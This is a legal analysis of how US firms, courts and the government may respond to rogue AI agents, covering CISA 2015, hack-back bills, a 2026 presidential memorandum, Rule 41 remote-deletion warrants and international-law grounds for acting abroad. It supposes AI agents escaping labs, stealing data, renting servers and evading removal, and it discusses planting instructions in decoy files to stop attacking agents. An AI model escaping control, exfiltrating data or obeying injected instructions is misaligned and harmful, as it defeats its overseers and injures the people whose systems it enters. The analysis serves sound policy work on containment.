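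## What private firms may do, alone and under government direction

The main federal law on how private firms may defend themselves against cyberattacks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act, which lawyers also call "CISA 2015"). The Act lets a firm defend its own network and, with written consent, other people's. In August 2026, President Trump ordered a program under which selected firms will hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf.

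### What the 2015 Act authorizes

Title 6 of the United States Code defines a "defensive measure" as an action, device, technique or other measure, applied to an information system or the information on it, that "detects, prevents, or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability." The threat or vulnerability need only be suspected. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it covers defense against an AI agent.

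The definition of a defensive measure excludes any measure that destroys, disables, substantially harms or provides unauthorized access to another owner's system or information without that owner's consent. It therefore covers a firewall rule but not a program that traces an intruder to their own computer and wipes its disk.

Section 104 of the Act allows a firm to use these measures on its own systems, and on those of another company or a government agency that has consented in writing. The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law," a far broader exemption than that in the counter-drone statutes, which override only the laws they list. This breadth does little harm because the firm may act only on systems whose owners have agreed.

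Consent has to come from someone entitled to give it. On a rented server, it can be hard to tell who that is, because the hosting company owns the hardware but its customer controls the files. A security firm removing a rogue agent from one would be safest with permission from both.

The Act authorizes firms to operate defensive measures but doesn't protect them from lawsuits for operating them. Section 106 requires courts to dismiss suits against firms only for monitoring systems or sharing threat information in line with the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities protected from liability, but section 106 contains no such protection.

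Suppose a payroll company blocks a range of internet addresses to keep an agent out, and a client whose address is in that range can't pay its staff for two days. The Act authorized the blocking, but the client can still sue for breach of contract. The payroll company could argue that the "notwithstanding" clause defeats the claim. The company would have to win that argument in court, whereas a suit over its monitoring should end early.

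### Whether the Act is in force

The 2015 Act was in force in early December 2026, but only through December 11, under the latest of several short extensions. Congress wrote it to last ten years. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, came back on November 12, lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, and returned in February with a new end date of September 30.

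The Act's extension runs to December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 expires the same day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. On November 30, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that party leaders had not agreed on a replacement, although another stopgap appeared inevitable. That stopgap will probably include another short extension of the Act.

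A long renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Supporters might get around him by using the annual defense bill. The version that passed the House would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but by November the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

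A firm doesn't need the Act to block traffic on its own network, so firewalls remain legal if the Act lapses. But the firm loses the Act's protection from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when it monitors its systems or warns other firms about an attack. The Congressional Research Service thought the market for selling security services to other companies "may collapse" without the Act, which seems too pessimistic. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" while the Act's future was in doubt, though new organizations may have held back from joining in.

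Daniel also thought the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. It would still help if Congress made clear that a firm may share the details that identify a rogue agent, such as the accounts it uses and the text of its instructions.

### A firm under attack by an AI agent

Imagine that an AI agent breaks into a company that processes hospital bills and starts copying patient files to a server in Ohio. A cloud company owns the server and rents it to an architecture firm. The agent got into the server with a password it stole from the architects. The billing company has found the server's address and is considering five responses.

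| Response | Status under federal law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent's traffic | Lawful | The company acts only on its own network |
| Plant decoy files and passwords | Lawful if they do no harm elsewhere | The decoys sit on the company's own network |
| Hide a tracking beacon in a file the agent steals | Doubtful | The beacon makes someone else's computer send information |
| Delete the stolen files from the server | Criminal without consent | The company enters the server and destroys data on it |
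| Disable the server | Criminal without consent | The company intentionally damages someone else's machine |

State and foreign computer-crime laws could apply as well.

The main legal risk of blocking is a claim from a customer whom the company cuts off by mistake. Decoys are also fairly safe legally. The company could fill a folder with invented patient records, or plant a fake administrator password that sets off an alarm when anyone tries it.

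The company could also plant instructions in decoy files for AI agents built on language models, which sometimes follow instructions they find in the files they open. Planting a sentence that tells the agent to stop would probably be lawful. Telling it to erase the server would be much riskier, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) ban on sending damaging code also covers "information." The company could argue that the agent did the erasing, but the company would have intended that result. This defense appears to be untested.

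A simple beacon is a link, hidden in a document, to an image on the company's server. If a thief opens the document, the thief's software requests the image, which reveals the computer's internet address to the company. The company can argue that it never entered anyone's computer, because the thief took the file and the thief's own software made contact. A prosecutor could answer that the company had planted a device to extract information from a machine it had no permission to use. The prosecutor's argument is stronger if the beacon runs its own code and reports which files are on the machine.

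The 2015 Act doesn't settle the question, because it authorizes measures on the firm's own systems and a beacon operates elsewhere. The beacon also may not help much. An agent might read the document as plain text and never request the image, and if it did request it, the address would lead to the architects.

Deleting the stolen files is a crime even if the company finds the server's password in the agent's code. In a 2012 online debate, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, defended something close to a victim's right to destroy its own stolen data. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that the CFAA protects computers, whoever owns the data on them. Kerr has the better reading, because the offense is accessing "a computer without authorization." Deleting the files would also destroy evidence and might achieve little, since the agent could have made another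 copy.

Disabling the server would be worse, because the architects would lose access to their own drawings. A third participant in the 2012 debate, Eugene Volokh, suggested that the traditional right to defend property might excuse some hacking back. That theory is untested, and a company that relied on it would risk prison.

The billing company can lawfully reach the server by asking the cloud company or the architects for help. The cloud company can suspend the account if its contract with the architects allows it, or the architects can give the billing company written permission to remove the agent. Deleting the files without that permission would be a crime. If neither responds, the billing company has to turn to the police or the courts.

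### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to give victims more freedom by introducing the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, each time with a Democratic co-sponsor. Both bills died in committee.

The bills would have made beacons lawful under the CFAA if they did not destroy data, impair the attacker's computer or open a back door into it. The bills would also have let the victim of a persistent intrusion enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or study the attacker's methods. The victim could have destroyed its own stolen files there, but not anyone else's data.

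The bills offered a defense to prosecution for these intrusions, so the government could still charge a company, which would then have to raise the defense at trial. Anyone in the United States whom the company harmed could still sue it. The bills required a company to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgment before acting, but did not require the FBI's approval. The protection would have expired after two years.

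Supporters argued that victims can't rely on the police. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1 percent of malicious cyber incidents led to any enforcement action against the attackers. A victim may know within minutes where its data is going. This is a strong argument for letting someone act faster, but it doesn't establish that the victim should be the one to act. A company intent on protecting its own files has little reason to care whether its intrusion ruins an FBI investigation.

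Critics worried most about hitting the wrong computer. In January 2010 the New York Times reported that Google had discovered hackers in its network and then gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it suspected was the source. Google's engineers found signs of attacks on at least 33 other companies and evidence that the people responsible were in mainland China. The case supports both sides, because Google learned something valuable but the computer it entered was apparently a stop on the attackers' route.

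The bills called such machines intermediary computers and, to protect them, withheld the defense from anyone who intentionally broke into one. The architects' server in the example would probably be an intermediary computer, so the billing company could not have gone in to delete its files, even under a law written to allow hacking back.

Critics also feared escalation. A company that thinks it is chasing thieves may break into a foreign intelligence service's computer, and that country may blame the US government. This risk is lower with a rogue AI that no state controls, although the company would first have to know that no state controls it. The risk to bystanders is higher, because such an agent is likely to run on rented or stolen accounts. The case for speed is stronger against an AI agent, but the bills would have made the company wait for the FBI to acknowledge its message while the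 agent kept copying files.

### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, set up a program under which a firm may hack only on the government's behalf and only in operations the government has approved. The program is more restrained than the March 2026 cyber strategy, in which the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" (Paul, Weiss, *White House establishes program to allow private sector to engage in certain*).

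The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, an existing federal body that works against transnational crime. The Justice and Homeland Security departments each name one director. To take part, firms must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments. They can then carry out surveillance operations, which secretly enter a computer to collect information, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data.

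Being attacked doesn't by itself allow a victim to take part. The billing company could hire an approved firm, give it evidence about the intruder and let it propose an operation. The proposal would go to the government, and nobody could act on it until the directors had reviewed it and sent the firm written approval and instructions.

It is less clear whether one director or both must sign off on an operation. One clause lets each director approve operations by his own department's personnel after "coordination" with the other, while another has the directors review every proposal and approve it in writing. On the stricter reading, both must sign. If coordination is enough, the departments could have the kind of dispute that closed the airspace over El Paso.

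Neither director may approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The public text names nobody else who may approve such an operation. Wiping a criminal group's servers would usually stay below this limit because it damages data and doesn't hurt anyone, but shutting down a data center that also serves a hospital might exceed it.

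If a firm finds that it has mistakenly hit an American's computer or one in the United States, it must stop, limit its handling of what it collected and notify the center immediately. Any planned activity aimed at an American first needs the legally required authorization, which may mean a court order.

The two departments may also require a firm to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. That loss would be a far greater burden for a small firm than for a large one, although the memorandum says the program should be open to both. The public text does not set the money aside for bystanders whose computers the firm damages.

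The memorandum left most of the practical rules to operating procedures, due by October 11, 2026. These had to cover how firms qualify, how agencies avoid interfering with one another's operations, and how officials confirm that a target is a criminal group. The memorandum does not require the directors to publish the procedures, and some must follow a classified annex. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort."

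### Why this is contracting, and what liability remains

Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) calls the participating firms contractors. The term is accurate because the government chooses the target and the timing, and the operation is legally its own. A law that allowed hacking back would leave those choices to the victim. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), likewise puts the firms under the government's "direction, control, and authority."

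The arrangement has to work this way because a president can't repeal the CFAA by memorandum. Section 1030(f) exempts the lawfully authorized activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and the White House closely followed its wording when it placed the program within "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement." A contractor can reasonably argue that it is performing the agency's activity when it carries out an approved operation. But the exception does not mention contractors, and a court could ask how closely the agency supervised the work.

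A firm that goes beyond its instructions is in a much weaker legal position. If the directors approve copying files from one server and an employee also wipes the server next to it, the wiping is not part of the government's operation, and the firm could face prosecution for it.

Lawsuits are a separate risk. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor was not liable for harm caused by work that the government had validly authorized. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), it refused to extend that protection to a contractor that had allegedly violated both federal law and the government's instructions. A firm that kept within a written approval could therefore defend itself fairly well in an American court. But the memorandum's public text doesn't give the firm immunity or promise that the government will pay its legal costs, so the firm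 would have to negotiate any such promise in its contract. American approval also wouldn't bind prosecutors in a foreign country whose computers the firm had entered.

### Whether a rogue AI could be a "foreign group"

The program may target only a "foreign group" that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests. The group must not be part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. The memorandum does not define "group". Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists typical crimes such as ransomware, email fraud and sextortion, all of which are normally committed by people.

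If a foreign gang uses an AI agent to break into American hospitals, the program can act because the gang is the group and the agent is its tool. The program would cover an agent like the one in the Argentine healthcare network if foreign criminals used it against an American target.

An agent that nobody directs does not fit the memorandum's terms well. The memorandum uses the word "group" to define a "criminal organization." A swarm of such agents might be a group in the everyday sense, but software cannot commit a crime under the CFAA without a human who has the required intent. The word "foreign" is another obstacle, because if the agent escaped from a laboratory in California and rented servers in Finland, only the servers would be foreign. Copies running in the United States would be even harder to act against, since firms must stop when they find that they have hit an American system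 by mistake.

Responders may not know at first whether a person is behind the agent. They would have to gather that evidence outside the program, because its surveillance operations are also limited to criminal groups. They would then need written approval for each operation, which would add further delay even if the directors worked quickly.

One part of the definition would still be useful in a law on rogue AI. It lets officials assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows a connection, whereas section 1642 of the 2018 defense act requires them to identify a state first. A law on rogue AI could similarly let responders presume that no state is running an attacking agent, so that they could take a mild step, such as cutting off its server, without days of investigation. The presumption would be dangerous for destructive steps, because if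 it were wrong, the United States might unintentionally attack another government's computers.

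## Getting a court's permission to clean other people's computers

If a rogue AI agent is running on a bystander's server and neither the owner nor the hosting company responds, federal agents can ask a judge for a warrant to enter the server remotely. The FBI has used such warrants to delete malicious software from thousands of American computers whose owners mostly didn't know about it.

### The 2016 change to Rule 41

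Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. Until December 2016, with few exceptions, it let magistrate judges approve searches only within their own districts, and the country has 94 districts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), agents investigating a large computer crime might need warrants in dozens of districts, and they couldn't tell which court to ask if a suspect hid a computer's location.

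The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2014) proposed amending the rules to let a judge in any district where related criminal activity may have occurred approve a remote search outside that district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is. The second is when agents are investigating a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on damaging computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts. The statute defines damage broadly, so the damage can be slight.

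Agents still need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to give the owner a copy of the warrant. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 3103a, lets a judge delay that notice if immediate notice might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence. The delay normally can't exceed 30 days, but a judge can allow longer if the facts justify it.

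The rule allows agents to "seize or copy" stored information and doesn't mention deleting it. The Justice Department treats deletion as a kind of seizure, which is reasonable for a file that hackers put on a computer. Changing a router's settings, as the FBI did in 2026, is harder to describe as a seizure.

### What the FBI sent to the machines

| Operation | Starting point | Court permission | Time between | Machines cleaned |
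|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | 2008: about 378,000 PCs infected | April 2011 | About three years | 19,000, with the malware stopped on many more |
| Exchange | March 2, 2021: Microsoft discloses the attacks | April 9, 2021 | 38 days | Hundreds |
| PlugX | September 2023: earliest counted calls to the hackers' server | August 28, 2024 | Eleven months | About 4,258 |
| Masquerade | May 2025: the campaign starts on a small scale | By April 2026 | Up to eleven months | Thousands |
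| Gootloader | 2018: first infections | By November 2026 | About eight years | Over 100 servers |

The Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords from infected PCs. Krebs on Security (2011) gives a 2008 estimate of its size. Rule 41 had not yet changed, so the Justice Department filed a civil suit in Connecticut against 13 unnamed defendants. The court let the government seize 29 domain names and respond to the infected computers itself. According to the Justice Department (2011), the government seized five of the criminals' servers and set up two substitutes. When an infected PC requested instructions, a substitute server sent a command that made the malware stop running.

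That command left the program on the disk, and eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* called it a temporary fix because Coreflood ran again whenever the PC restarted. The FBI asked owners for written consent to remove Coreflood permanently, and uninstalled it from 19,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. The FBI had tested the uninstall command but warned owners that it might still damage their machines.

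In early 2021 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small scripts that let an outsider control a server over the web. The FBI and CISA first urged owners to remove them. A scan on March 31 still found web shells on some servers, and the FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to find or remove them. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the plan a judge approved, under which agents would enter each web shell's password, copy the shell as evidence and send it a one-line command to delete itself. The FBI had tested the command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert on the code. The warrant did not let agents change how the servers worked, so they did not remove other malware or patch the flaws that had let the hackers in.

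The PlugX malware spread through USB drives and let Chinese state-sponsored hackers copy and delete files. The version that the FBI targeted received commands from one server. The French company Sekoia.io found that this server could send a command that made PlugX delete itself, and French police gained access to the server. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the command would make PlugX delete its files and the settings that launched it at startup, then stop and erase its own program. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. Before sending it, agents requested each infected computer's internet address so that only American computers would receive the command. The command did not clean USB drives, so an infected drive could bring PlugX back.

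Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on April 7, 2026, went further than deleting files. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of home and office routers to send some users to fake websites that stole their passwords. The FBI's commands collected evidence, restored the proper settings and blocked the Russians' way in. The government tested the commands on the affected TP-Link models with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the FBI had reached thousands of routers without telling the owners first. Many of the hacked routers were too old to get updates, and their owners still had to replace them.

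The newest case is Gootloader, which criminals spread through hacked websites and used to prepare ransomware attacks. On November 12, 2026, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced its removal from more than 100 servers. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the wider operation, by police in nine countries, cleaned 681 websites. By October the FBI had found more than 1,000 infected sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *FBI Says SEO Poisoning Led To $28 Million In Ransomware Payments*. Gootloader had also infected at least 25,000 computers, and cleaning a website does not remove the malware from its visitors' computers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, was helping internet providers find those victims.

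Only the Exchange gap in the table starts from a public disclosure, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. Judges probably caused little of the delay. The FBI had to understand the malware and test a command, and before the Exchange operation it gave owners a chance to act first. It would have less time with an AI agent that noticed the clean-up and moved elsewhere. Human hackers behind a botnet (a network of infected computers under common control) of more than 200,000 devices have already tried, and failed, to block an FBI operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

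### Court orders for private companies

A company can't get a search warrant, so Microsoft and Google instead file civil suits against unnamed hackers, often under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the federal racketeering law. They ask for the first order ex parte, meaning the judge hears only their side, so the hackers get no warning. The order typically requires the companies that manage domain names to hand over the ones the malware uses. Infected machines then connect to the plaintiff's server instead of the criminals'. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, after which the judge can replace it with a longer injunction.

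In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Google an injunction against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. In June 2026 Microsoft treated two kinds of malware, Amadey and StealC, as a single racketeering conspiracy, according to ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*. StealC still had servers in November, when police and their partners took down another 102 of them, Help Net Security reported.

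Hearing only one side also makes mistakes more likely. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an ex parte order over 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals were using. Microsoft then made a technical error that cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers.

These orders usually cut malware off from its controller but leave it on infected computers, as the 2020 action against TrickBot did. They would do less against AI agents that message each other directly. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a botnet whose infected computers passed commands directly to one another. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike worked with the government to divert that traffic, but the infected machines still needed cleaning.

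### The privacy objection

Critics opposed the change to Rule 41 from the start. *Government Seeks Expanded Hacking Ability in Criminal Investigations* (2014), from the technology trade group CCIA, warned that the change would essentially allow the government to hack computers worldwide. Civil-liberties groups also worried about the second situation, which the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) discusses. The damaged computers in that situation belong mostly to crime victims, so one judge can let agents into thousands of innocent people's machines. Senator Ron Wyden led an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to block the amendment.

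The Justice Department replied that the amendment settled only which judge could approve a search and created no new power to search. It said that agents would still need probable cause, and that the alternative was to leave criminals in control of the victims' computers.

On botnets, the government has the better argument. The hackers could already read the owners' files, while the PlugX warrant barred the FBI from copying any content. The Justice Department (2023) also excluded the content of communications in its application against another botnet, Qakbot. Asking every owner for consent would also leave most machines infected, as the Coreflood case showed.

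But the objection still has force, because no one represents the owners when the judge hears the application. The judge has to rely on the FBI's account of its own tests, and notice comes too late for an owner to refuse. The FBI asked internet providers to pass on its PlugX notices, and an owner whose computer it cleaned in August 2024 might not have found out until January 2025.

### Where a rogue AI would not fit

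Rule 41 is written for cases where someone has committed a crime. If an agent escaped by accident and nobody directed it, there may be no violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to investigate, because nobody had the required intent. Early on, a judge might accept that a person is probably behind an intrusion, but that becomes harder to argue once the developer reports that the agent escaped by itself.

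Congress could fix this by letting a judge issue a warrant on proof that an AI system is running without the permission of its developer, its operator and the computer's owner. The Constitution doesn't limit warrants to crimes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required warrants for routine housing inspections but said officials could get them without evidence of a violation in a particular home. Congress would also have to drop the damage requirement, because an agent that rents a server with stolen money may not have damaged it.

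Removing a rogue AI agent may be technically harder than removing malware. The best-documented operations used access or commands that the malware or the hackers had already provided, such as PlugX's self-delete command. A rogue AI agent might have no such command, so investigators would need help from the hosting company or a way to break in. Testing would also be less reliable, because copies of an AI agent may behave differently on different machines. Investigators would find it difficult to keep a promise not to read the owner's content if the AI agent had mixed the owner's files with its own notes.

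### Could a judge approve a standing warrant?

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the things to be seized. This requirement was meant to ban general warrants, which had let British officials search wherever they liked. The Exchange warrant easily met the requirement because it listed the web address of every web shell.

The PlugX warrants were looser. They covered any American computer infected with one version of PlugX, and the FBI would identify each computer when it contacted the server. Read literally, they included computers infected after the judge had signed. The government obtained nine 14-day warrants, which together covered 126 of the 128 days from August 28, 2024, to January 3, 2025. For four months, the FBI therefore had something close to a standing warrant.

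An earlier case supports describing computers in a warrant by what they do. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for child sexual abuse material, and a judge let it search the computers of people who logged in over a period of up to 30 days, as *United States v. Perdue* recounts. Nobody knew in advance who those people would be. Many trial judges found the description specific enough, but appeals courts often allowed the evidence because agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. That left it less settled whether such a description satisfies the Constitution. The official note to the 2016 amendment also leaves courts to decide how specific a warrant must be.

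Judges could probably approve longer periods too. Narcity's *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* reports that in 2024 a Canadian court gave the country's spy service a 120-day warrant to neutralize two known botnets, and later renewed it for another 120 days. An American civil injunction can also last for months, and a judge can change it as the malware spreads. The Justice Department requested such a change in its *Motion to Modify Preliminary Injunction*, to keep the operators of Dridex, a banking malware, from retaking infected computers. But a civil suit needs a defendant, and an AI agent with no owner cannot be one.

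A warrant for whichever AI system goes rogue next year would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court allows warrants that take effect only when a stated event happens, such as the delivery of a package. But under *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the judge must find probable cause that the event will happen and that agents will then find evidence in a particular place. No one can show that today about an unknown AI system on an unknown server. A warrant for "any computer running a rogue AI" would also let the FBI make the judge's decision about which systems are rogue.

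Once investigators have identified an AI agent, a court could therefore authorize action against its future copies. The warrant would need to identify the copies by the same kind of evidence used in a declaration of hostile status, and investigators would have to return to the judge when that evidence went out of date.

### Judges on call and pre-drafted applications

For a new agent, the government could prepare the application in advance instead of the warrant. Much of the text would be the same each time, including the legal authority, the request to delay notice and the limits on copying files. Investigators would add what the agent had done, how to recognize its copies, what command they wanted to send and how they had tested it. The judge should sign only after seeing these facts. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected a warrant whose list of items was largely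 blank when the judge signed it and was filled in during the search.

Judges can issue warrants quickly. Federal rules let an agent swear to an application by telephone, as the FBI did for PlugX. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had returned drunk-driving warrants by email in as little as 15 minutes. That is about as long as the Argentine password theft took. But such a warrant concerns one driver and a routine blood test. A judge who had never seen an application about an AI agent would need longer, so the courts would have to train a small group of judges and keep one on call at all hours.

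If even that is too slow, agents can sometimes act without a warrant to prevent imminent injury or the destruction of evidence. Courts decide afterwards, case by case, whether the emergency was real, so agents can't be sure beforehand that a court will agree with them. Britain has a more formal procedure, in which a judge reviews urgent warrants after they take effect.

Testing is likely to be the slowest step, and a judge can't speed it up. Agents could first ask for a warrant to pause the program or cut its network connection, then ask for permission to delete it once they had tested the deletion command. The first request would need less proof of safety, because a pause is easier to reverse than a deletion.

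## Acting on computers in other countries

The FBI sent the PlugX malware's self-delete command only to computers in the United States. An American warrant doesn't give the FBI the right to change a computer in Germany, and neither would an act of Congress. Congress can decide that an official who deletes a rogue AI agent abroad commits no crime under American law, but it cannot release the United States from its obligations to the country where the server is. That country may have done nothing wrong, because a rogue agent could rent a server almost anywhere.

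International law offers four possible justifications: the host country's consent, self-defense, countermeasures and necessity. Whether the United States needs one depends on a dispute about sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory.

### Whether entering a foreign computer breaches sovereignty

Governments agree that one country may not send police into another without permission, but they disagree about remote entry.

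Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and does not by itself forbid a cyber operation. In his view, an operation is unlawful only if it breaks a more specific rule, such as the ban on coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. Deleting a runaway program from a rented server coerces nobody, so it would probably need no justification under the British view. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar but vaguer position in the 2020 speech in which he described NSPM-13.

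France's defense ministry wrote in 2019 that a state's unauthorized entry into French systems may by itself breach French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, calling any unauthorized entry by one state into another's systems unlawful. Germany said in 2021 that sovereignty is a binding rule but that operations with negligible effects don't violate it. Under the German test, a state might lawfully pause a program on a foreign server but not wipe the whole server.

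Governments' actions are less consistent than their written positions. In July 2019 French police took over a server that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to delete Retadup from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The French defense ministry published its strict view of sovereignty two months later. No government is known to have protested, but that may only be because none minded the malware being removed.

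Russia did object to an American operation. After FBI agents logged in to servers in Russia and copied evidence against two hackers, Russia's security service charged one of the agents with hacking in 2002. Only the host country may enforce the law on its own territory, so the FBI could breach sovereignty even without damaging anything. Its exemption from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't make it the best agency to act abroad.

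The British view won't persuade a host country that rejects it, so a standing authorization should require a justification for any foreign entry.

### Consent

The government's consent is the safest justification. An operation it agrees to does not wrong it, as long as the operation stays within the agreed limits. The hosting company's permission is not enough, because a company can't waive its country's sovereignty.

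Asking the host country's police to disconnect a server is often simpler, because then no foreign official has to access the server. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires each member to keep a contact point staffed around the clock. The contact can help preserve evidence quickly, but the treaty doesn't oblige the host country to delete a program. Even a willing country needs time to find the right hosting company and check its own law.

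Asking the host government can also be dangerous, because if the server holds a full copy of a leading AI model, the request reveals where the copy is. A rival government could then keep the copy, though an ally might be trusted to destroy it.

### Self-defense against an attacker with no state behind it

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, which would exclude the theft of passwords.

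The article doesn't specify that the attacker must be a state. After September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council recognized the right of self-defense even though al-Qaeda was a private group. But in 2004 the court described the right as a response to an attack by one state on another, and in 2005 it declined to decide whether large attacks by irregular forces could trigger the right.

Countries that accept self-defense against private groups still have to explain why they may act inside a state that did not attack them. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014, it told the UN that a country may defend itself inside another country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. Australia, Canada and Turkey made similar arguments. Mexico and Brazil have criticized the doctrine because they fear it would weaken the ban on force.

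The law professor Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that the victim state should normally first ask the host state to deal with the threat and give it a reasonable time to respond. That is hard when an attack takes minutes. Syria was "unable" because it had lost control of much of its territory, but it would stretch the word to call Switzerland unable if its police merely needed until morning to find a server.

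The United States should also be wary of a loose test because it hosts many AI developers and data centers. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The breach fell well short of an armed attack, but if a host country that responded slowly counted as unable to respond, a country suffering a worse incident could claim a right to enter servers in Virginia.

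### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, taken to make that state stop breaking international law. A host state that does not know about the agent on its territory has probably not broken any law, so countermeasures against it are unavailable at first.

That could change once the United States tells the host about the agent. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland accept that this duty covers computers, but Britain doubts that a specific rule exists for cyberspace. Britain's position therefore makes it easier to enter a foreign server without an excuse, but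 harder to show that a host that ignored a warning acted unlawfully.

Countermeasures are poorly suited to this problem even when the host state refuses to help. They must aim to make the host state meet its obligations, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible, so cutting the agent's connection would be easier to defend than deleting the agent. The injured state must also ask the host state to comply before acting, although in an urgent case it may skip the usual steps of giving notice of its plans and offering to negotiate.

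### Necessity

Necessity is the only one of the four justifications that covers action in a country that has done nothing wrong and has not consented, when there has been no armed attack. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes it as a defense for breaching an obligation to a "less imperilled State."

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), sets two main conditions for a state to plead necessity. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril," and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted necessity as part of customary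 law.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) uses the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, as an example. Britain tried other ways of dealing with the spill, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Although the ship was outside British waters, no country protested. As with the tanker, the danger from a rogue agent on a foreign server comes from the thing itself, whoever is to blame.

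The "only way" condition is the hardest to meet. A state can't plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. If Swiss police could disconnect a server before anyone got hurt, or an American hospital could block its traffic, the United States couldn't plead necessity for breaking in. It would also have trouble meeting the condition if the agent had dozens of other copies, because deleting one might not end the danger.

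The state must also not have contributed to the emergency. In 2005 arbitrators rejected Argentina's plea of necessity over its financial crisis, partly because its own policies had helped cause it. A private developer's mistake isn't automatically the government's, but the host country could argue that the US government knew AI agents were escaping from tests and did too little about it. Strict containment rules for American developers would therefore strengthen America's legal case for acting abroad.

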